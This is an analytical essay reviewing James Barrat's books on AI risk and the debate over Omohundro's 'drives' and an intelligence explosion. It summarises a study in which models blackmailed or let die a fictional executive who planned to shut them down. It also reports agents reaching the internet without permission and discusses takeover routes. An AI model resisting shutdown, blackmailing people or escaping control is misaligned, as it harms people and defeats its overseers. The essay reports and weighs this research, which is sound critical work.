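The most important objection came from Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, in a New Yorker article of October 2013 that the Oxford Martin School has reprinted. Marcus thought Barrat had a strong case that people should be "at least a little worried", and he expected machines to be smarter than humans at almost everything before the end of the century. But he called it "glib" to presume, as Omohundro had, that a smart enough chess robot might also want to build a spaceship to get more resources. He said the same of the general claim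 that every sufficiently complex system with a goal will try to preserve itself and acquire resources. He noted that IBM's Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had never "shown the slightest interest in acquiring resources".

Deep Blue is a good counterexample to the general claim. It was complex, had a goal, and played better chess than any human, but it did not have the drives.

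Barrat's claim was narrower, however. The sentence Marcus quotes from the book is about "a self-aware, self-improving, goal-seeking system", and the Science News review also ties the drives to such systems. Deep Blue only searched chess moves, and no chess move could have got it another processor. It would have ignored resources whether Omohundro was right or wrong, so its behaviour is no evidence against him.

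This reply made the claim hard to test. No machine in 2013 could plan in the wider world and predict what would happen to itself, so Barrat could not give an example of the drives.

Even a machine that could do both would not always have reason to build the spaceship. Suppose a robot's goal is to win as many games as it can in the next *T* years, and it can stop playing for *b* years to build something that lets it play *k* times as fast. Building wins it more games only if *k*(*T* − *b*) is greater than *T*, or *T* is greater than *kb*/(*k* − 1). If a spaceship takes 50 years to build and doubles the robot's speed, the robot should build it only if it expects to have more than a century in total. If it can double its speed by taking a day to seize someone else's computers, it will win more games as long as it has more than two days. So Marcus was right that the spaceship is a stretch for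 most goals, but smaller and nearer resources are much less of a stretch.

Marcus then conceded that the danger could become real, because "the goals of machines could change as they get smarter". In Omohundro's argument, by contrast, the robot's goal is always to win at chess, and it seeks resources for that purpose. A machine whose goals changed might also be dangerous, but its new goals might equally be harmless.

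Bayesian Investor raised a subtler doubt about what a chess-playing machine's goal would be. A programmer might define winning as producing moves that lead to checkmate under the rules, and the machine could then turn the planet into computing hardware to find better moves. Or the machine might understand that its makers just wanted a good game. The reviewer thought software smart enough to take over the world might well be smart enough to grasp what its makers wanted. But understanding what people meant doesn't make a machine act on it, and Barrat's opponents would need to explain why it would.

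Marcus ended by saying that nobody knew what risks lay ahead, "but Barrat is right to ask". According to a summary of his later article, *Artificial Intelligence Isn't a Threat–Yet* (2014), Marcus thought the existential threat was still many decades off and the nearer problem was how much power people were already giving to automated systems.

### Testing the drives on language models

With large language models, researchers had a better system to test than Deep Blue, because a model such as Anthropic's Claude can write plans, send emails and reason about its own replacement. In his 2026 interview with WXXI, Barrat said experiments by Anthropic and others had found the traits Omohundro predicted.

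The best known is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several developers. In its main scenario, a model manages email for a fictional company and reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Many of the models threatened to expose him, though nobody had told them to blackmail anyone. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made the threat in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

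In a second, more extreme scenario, the executive is trapped in a server room where the oxygen and temperature have reached lethal levels. The model can cancel an automatic alert that would summon help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs, leaving him to die. Anthropic called this set-up extremely contrived.

Barrat seems to have had this scenario in mind when he told WXXI about an AI that "arranged" for its maker to be gassed in a place without oxygen, because he was planning to unplug it. He said that it happened "in a toy way", but he changed the story. In the scenario, the model stopped a rescue, but it did not put the man in the room or remove the oxygen. The man was an executive at an invented company, not the model's maker. Barrat added that such stories are "nightmare stories and they are real", and a listener could easily have thought that an AI had tried to kill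 a real person.

The accurate version is still worrying, because it is evidence against the idea that self-preservation can appear only if somebody programs it, and models from competing companies behaved in similar ways. But Anthropic had designed the scenarios to leave the models few other ways of avoiding replacement, and had put the compromising email where they would find it. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. When Claude Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that the situation seemed real, it blackmailed the executive 55 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent when it wrote that it was probably in a test. If those remarks reflect what the model believed, the difference makes the result more worrying. But they may not, and Anthropic said at the time that it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

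It is also unclear whether Omohundro's theory explains the models' behavior. Some resorted to blackmail even when they were told that their replacement would pursue the same goal. A system that planned only to achieve that goal would have had little reason to resist being replaced. The models had learned from human writing, including stories about people and computers fighting to survive, and may have been imitating those stories. Imitation could be as harmful as a calculated drive, but engineers might be able to train it away, whereas Omohundro's drives should return whenever a capable machine has an open-ended goal.

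The scenarios also cover only part of Omohundro's list. They test whether a model protects itself or its goal, and give little evidence of whether it would gather resources. As evidence of that drive, Barrat told WXXI's listeners that the size of the data centres showed AI was "a hungry beast". When a listener objected that people were building the data centres, Barrat answered that it was "just a matter of time" before data centres built themselves. The listener was right about the evidence, because companies build data centres to make money and would do so even if AI had no drives.

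The models also had an easy task, since they were given the secret and only had to send a threatening email. To take over, a machine would have to escape its owners, keep itself running on computers that people could switch off, and carry out a long plan despite opposition. Blackmail in a simulated office shows that a model may be willing to work against people, as a takeover would require, but it is little evidence that the model could succeed.

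### From Musk's tweet to the 2023 edition

The book's most famous admirer was Elon Musk. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and warned that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* reports that he also suggested Barrat's book, and The CEO Library quotes him as calling it "also worth reading".

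Musk seems to have said only that the book was worth reading, after recommending a different one, but later coverage presented this as a stronger endorsement. Money's *5 Books About the Future That Tech Billionaire Elon Musk Swears By* included the book in a list that Money had compiled from his various recommendations, and Business Insider's *11 books Elon Musk thinks everyone should read* did much the same. In 2023 The Bookseller's trade report *Quercus buys Barrat's book on AI* stated that Musk had named it one of "the five books everyone should read about the future", which seems to combine the two headlines.

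Musk's warnings brought the subject far more attention than any review had. In October 2014 he told an audience at MIT that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". Others thought such warnings were a distraction. The investor Roger McNamee had told CNBC that there was a good chance people would pollute the earth beyond repair long before anyone got AI to work.

Barrat grew more confident as the technology improved. In 2017 he told Mountain Beltway that the speed of progress in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had surprised everyone who followed AI. While he was writing the book, Ben Goertzel had told him that the field needed a technical breakthrough, and deep learning seemed to be it. Barrat then expected AGI around 2030 and possibly as early as 2025, although he recalled that the AI makers he had polled gave an average answer of 2045. By his own account,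 2025 passed without AGI, but 2030 is still ahead.

Opinion among AI's leaders moved towards Barrat's view in the spring of 2023. In March, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders asked laboratories to pause training of the most powerful systems for six months. Then the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped to pioneer the methods behind ChatGPT, resigned from Google. Hamilton (2023) described him as having serious second thoughts about his life's work. At the end of May, Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023).

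Ten years earlier, Baum had written that most AI researchers weren't even worried. The statement supports Baum's claim that the risk deserves serious attention, but its signatories did not necessarily accept Barrat's whole, stronger argument. The statement gives no probability or date, and mentions neither an intelligence explosion nor drives. Someone who rejected the Busy Child story but feared that people would use AI to design a plague could have signed it.

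The Bookseller reported that Jon Butler of the British publisher Quercus happened to read an American copy that spring and bought the rights at once. The first British edition came out in July 2023. Quercus announced that the intelligence explosion Barrat had predicted was now ripping through our culture. This confused the rapid spread of ChatGPT with an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, which requires machines that design better machines. Barrat was more careful in his statement for the announcement, saying only that AI would "soon be able to improve its own intelligence".

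Barrat's new preface for the edition opens with Hinton's resignation. He is glad that so many researchers have joined him in raising the alarm, but he blames greedy technology executives for releasing language models to the public without control, and says he is frightened.

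## The Intelligence Explosion and Barrat's position in 2025 and 2026

*The Intelligence Explosion*, Barrat's second book on AI, came out in September 2025. He had asked readers to imagine a dangerous machine in 2013, but now he could start with products they had on their phones. He argued that the faults of those products would lead, by way of AGI, to the disaster he had described in his first book.

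### From invented facts to superintelligence

Barrat (2025), in *The intelligence explosion*, first discusses the explosion in the sixth of thirteen chapters. Before that he examines generative AI, models such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code after training on large amounts of data. One chapter's subtitle is "unreliable, unpredictable, and illegal".

It is unreliable because it makes things up. In *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, his own summary of the book, Barrat imagines a chatbot citing a 2019 Stanford study that links daily chocolate to better memory. Neither the study nor its author exists. It is unpredictable because larger models pick up skills that nobody programmed, such as translating languages, and because even their designers don't understand how they work. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "We have absolutely no idea how it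 works." "Illegal" refers to copyright, since AI companies trained their models on books and pictures, often without their creators' permission. According to *The Intelligence Explosion*, Publishers Weekly's review of the book, Barrat also complains of bias and propaganda, and cites statistics on jobs already at risk.

Not all of these faults support his larger argument. A model that invents a citation has failed at a simple task, which is a good reason not to rely on it but little evidence that it could take over the world. The unexpected skills matter more because, if developers can't predict what their next model will be able to do, they may not know that it is dangerous until they have built it.

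Barrat says developers are building AGI anyway because the winner of the race could control industries around the world and decide the rules that others must follow. The book then gives three chapters to the intelligence explosion, one of them called "Two Roads to Ignition". In his summary, Barrat describes only I. J. Good's route, in which a machine as smart as a human might soon make itself smarter, and then do so again.

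Good's own argument started with a more capable machine, one better than any human at everything. A machine that only matches a human would be less able to start an explosion, because no single engineer could have built ChatGPT. Barrat must therefore also assume that the machine could run as thousands of copies or think much faster than people do. This is reasonable, since software is easy to copy, but it makes the explosion depend on how many computers are available.

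On alignment, Barrat repeats Bostrom's story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, and adds one about an AI that is told to eliminate cancer and does so by eliminating people. "Common sense is not something AI has ever demonstrated," he writes. That claim is too strong for current models. It is also the wrong explanation for these failures, since a superintelligence could know that its makers wanted living patients and still not care.

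Barrat also fears AI weapons, which could escalate a war before anyone had time to intervene. He compares them with the trading programs that caused the stock market's flash crash of May 2010. The comparison probably understates the problem, because missile strikes, unlike bad trades, can't be cancelled afterward. He worries about surveillance too, and mentions Gaza, Xinjiang and the Mexican border. None of these dangers requires superintelligence, so his warnings about them would apply even if an intelligence explosion never happened.

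### The reviews

Kirkus Reviews called *The Intelligence Explosion* "gripping" and "unsettling", and recommended its plentiful notes for further reading. The reviewer noted that Barrat acknowledges AI's real benefits in medicine, robotics and research. Barrat also compares releasing open-source AI code to publishing the plans for a nuclear bomb, a comparison the reviewer found chilling.

Publishers Weekly was less impressed, and its reviewer wrote that the book "frightens more than it convinces" and gives little space to other points of view. John had made the same complaint about the first book. It is more serious the second time because by 2025 Barrat had many more informed opponents to choose from.

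The publisher described the book as "neither alarmist nor naively optimistic", which is hard to square with Barrat's statement in it that he doesn't "think we're going to make it". Gary Marcus, who had called part of Barrat's case glib in 2013, gave the book an endorsement, which Goodreads reproduces. He thought AGI might be years or even decades away, but that Barrat was right that "we are not prepared". Marcus had not adopted Barrat's view of the timing, and he could agree about the lack of preparation without believing in an intelligence explosion.

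### What changed between 2013 and May 2026

On 12 May 2026 Barrat spent an hour on WXXI taking questions from the host, Evan Dawson, and from listeners. The table compares what he said there with his two books.

| | 2013 | 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds AGI | Probably the government | Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Companies; he admits he got this wrong |
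| Present harms | Mostly still to come | Invented facts, bias, lost jobs, surveillance | Chatbots and suicide, children's phones, AI targeting in war |
| Odds of survival | Extinction likely without careful preparation | He doesn't "think we're going to make it" | "Practically too late" |
| Remedy | A science of coexisting with intelligent machines | Oversight, regulation and transparency | "Unplug it" until inspectors exist |
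| Tone | An investigation with grim asides | "Some hope in these pages but not much" | He has stopped trying to be measured |

The biggest addition to Barrat's argument is the present harms, which in 2026 he presented as an early form of the takeover. If chatbots can already draw people into suicide, he argued, a superintelligence could defeat us by psychological manipulation alone. Chatbots also talk to much of the world, not just to guards like those the Busy Child had to persuade.

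Barrat's view of the odds has changed less than the table suggests. John quotes a line from the 2013 book that begins "If by some fluke we avoid an intelligence explosion". In a clip from the same year that Dawson played, Barrat told an audience that we could become the machines' tools, "if we continue to exist at all". In 2013 he thought disaster was likely unless people prepared. He has mostly dropped that condition, and by 2026 he thought people had not prepared. His tone also depends on the occasion. For example, his summary of the 2025 book ends with a paragraph on how to "stay in control".

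Barrat's proposed remedies did change. Asked on WXXI whether the first step was to stop, he said he had "no reservation" about unplugging AI. He would take it away from children, off the internet and out of sensitive infrastructure. He said that AI, unlike cars, aeroplanes and electric toys, had no safety tests to pass because rich men had "bought the regulators". He also wanted a "Los Alamos project" for safe AI because, he said, MIRI had worked on the problem for 20 years without getting anywhere.

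Barrat gave two conditions for switching AI back on. We would have to know what it is doing, and there would have to be an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He said "we should stop everything until we've got that". The second condition is much easier to meet, because governments could set up an inspectorate without anyone understanding the models. Barrat overstated the agency's powers. He said a country needs its approval to start up a nuclear plant, but national regulators license plants, and the agency's inspectors mainly check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. They can do that because uranium is measurable. AI inspectors could enforce a pause by counting chips and measuring electricity use, but if Barrat is right that the models are black boxes, they could not certify that a model was safe.

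Barrat's expectations about how any of this would happen also seem to conflict. He said it was "practically too late" and that nothing seemed to work. Yet in the last minute of the programme he predicted that China and the United States would cooperate, "because I think we're going to get scared". He quoted the ethicist Wendell Wallach's hope for a "chastening accident", one bad enough to teach people a lesson, but said he did not expect one because AI's accidents tend to be terminal. If so, governments would have to get scared before anything had gone badly wrong, and Barrat had just complained that they hadn't in the years since his first book.

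Events that summer suggest that he was too pessimistic about accidents. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, reached the internet without permission. Nobody had died, but OpenAI still paused one kind of training for its newest models for two weeks while staff tightened security, according to its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026).

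The same report shows how little a partial stop may achieve. In August OpenAI restricted work on a model called Astra because it might have critical hacking abilities. Computing power for Astra-class models then fell by 59 percent in a week, but about 85 percent of the freed computing power went to other models. Barrat's demand that everything stop at once at least avoids this problem.

### The listeners' objections

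One listener asked why an AI that resists being turned off would shut down the power grid. Barrat had said AI could kill us that way, citing an old estimate that only one American in ten would be alive a year after the grid failed. He answered that an AI would do it only once it had another source of power, or would cut off a region it did not depend on, such as the eastern seaboard if it "lived in California". The regional part of the answer works, because the eastern and western American grids run largely separately. But he did not explain how the AI would power itself, saying only, "It just will." An AI with its own power stations, and with machines to repair them and make new chips, would already have won, so the blackout can't explain how it won.

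Another listener called AI's chief executives "snake oil salesmen" who exaggerate what their products can do. Barrat never answered the charge. He talked about sentience and, when Dawson raised the point again, about data centres building themselves. Earlier in the programme he had strengthened the charge by saying that men like Sam Altman cared more about money than about saving the species. He could have replied that Geoffrey Hinton left Google before raising the alarm, or that exaggerating the risk that a product will kill its customers is unlikely to help sell it. But some of the best evidence on AI progress comes from the companies, so the listener had reason to be suspicious.

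The hardest objection came in the last minute, from a listener who wrote that if America stops, China and Russia will continue, and if every country signs a treaty, the intelligence services will continue, so our best bet is to have a powerful AI "in our corner". Barrat said he hoped that China also wanted to survive, and that its AI was not that great anyway. But China's laboratories are only months behind, so that lead would allow just a short pause. His hope about survival is sensible up to a point, because no government gains from building a machine that kills everyone. He did not address secret programmes, though his own inspectorate is a partial answer, since huge data centres are hard to hide. He also missed the obvious reply from *Our Final Invention*, that an AI powerful enough to fight the others is on our side only if somebody has solved alignment.

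By September, Barrat had an unexpected ally in Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). Scientists at a leading laboratory may therefore want to stop racing, though it is unclear whether they can do so alone.

### Is an explosion under way?

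Barrat's central forecast, as he told WXXI, is that once AI is as smart as we are, its intelligence will double regularly, probably within days or months, "until the end of time", and will soon be a million times ours. A millionfold gain requires about 20 doublings, which would take about three weeks at one a day or ten years at one every six months. His forecast therefore covers anything from a sudden catastrophe to a problem that develops over several governments' terms.

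He expects doubling because he sees nothing to suggest that intelligence stops at our level. There are dogs, then chimpanzees, then humans, and perhaps "a giant sky full of smart above us". That may well be true, but it isn't evidence of how fast AI will improve. He also mentioned water lilies that double every few days, though lilies stop spreading when they have covered the pond.

The forecast begins at human-level AI, so the events of 2026 can't refute it, but they do show that AI has started to speed up its own development. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In its September report, OpenAI had found that success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. The agents were much better at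 some jobs than others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing the complex code for running finished models, and that OpenAI still considers humans central.

Some accounts of this work overstate how advanced it is. OpenAI measured how long its agents ran and found that it came to 3.1 working days for each day its human researchers worked. Kahn wrote that the agents produce more than three days of research output per human day, but OpenAI had not measured how much they achieved, and it warned that overall progress would probably lag behind such numbers.

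The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The twofold estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take a good deal on trust.

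Doubling the pace of research is far from doubling intelligence every few days. If research stays at double speed, each year brings two years' worth of progress. That is a lot, but an intelligence explosion requires the speed to keep rising. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That result depends mostly on the assumption that the speed keeps rising.

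The speed of research might stay modest for a while and then jump. If AI does a share *a* of the research instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. Stan reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did with only light supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. At 26 percent, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, not counting AI's help with the remaining work. At 90 percent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. The last tasks left to people therefore matter most, and at OpenAI these include setting priorities and judging which ideas to pursue.

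Those Anthropic figures come from a warning that more than 20 researchers published on 28 September, among them Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They wrote that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion and compress years of progress into months or less, and that at the extreme, a loss of control could lead to human extinction. This is far closer to Barrat's position than the one-sentence statement of 2023, because it includes the intelligence explosion as well as the risk of extinction. But the researchers wrote that this "could" happen, while Barrat says it "will", and years of progress in months is still slower than the Busy Child's rate of improvement.

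The day before, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam had argued against an intelligence explosion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He accepts that AI is helping to improve itself, but calculates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. This would put *r*, the ratio of each gain to the last in Good's argument, at roughly 0.1 to 0.2. All the later improvements together would then add only 11 to 25 percent to the first one. Naam's main reason is that ideas get harder to find, so each step needs more money and computing power than the one before. He adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

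Naam saw no sign of acceleration, but METR reported one six weeks later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the change is clear only when the data include models that Anthropic has not released, which Naam could not see. Later work better supports Naam's point about rising costs. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has sped up but that each further unit of it costs more.

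Smith also gives the other side's best argument, from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel expects similar progress in AI research because, like mathematics, it offers results that a machine can check and thousands of chances to practise. He may be right, though an experiment on a large model takes far more time and hardware than checking a proof. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* partly answers this objection by pointing out that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need, so software might keep accelerating even on a fixed supply of chips.

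The evidence of late 2026 therefore supports Barrat on the first turn of the loop, but leaves open whether later turns will speed up or fade. Nothing measured so far resembles a doubling of intelligence within days. If the loop began to run away, people outside the companies might learn of it late, because the most capable models are unreleased. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even in public models, the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.
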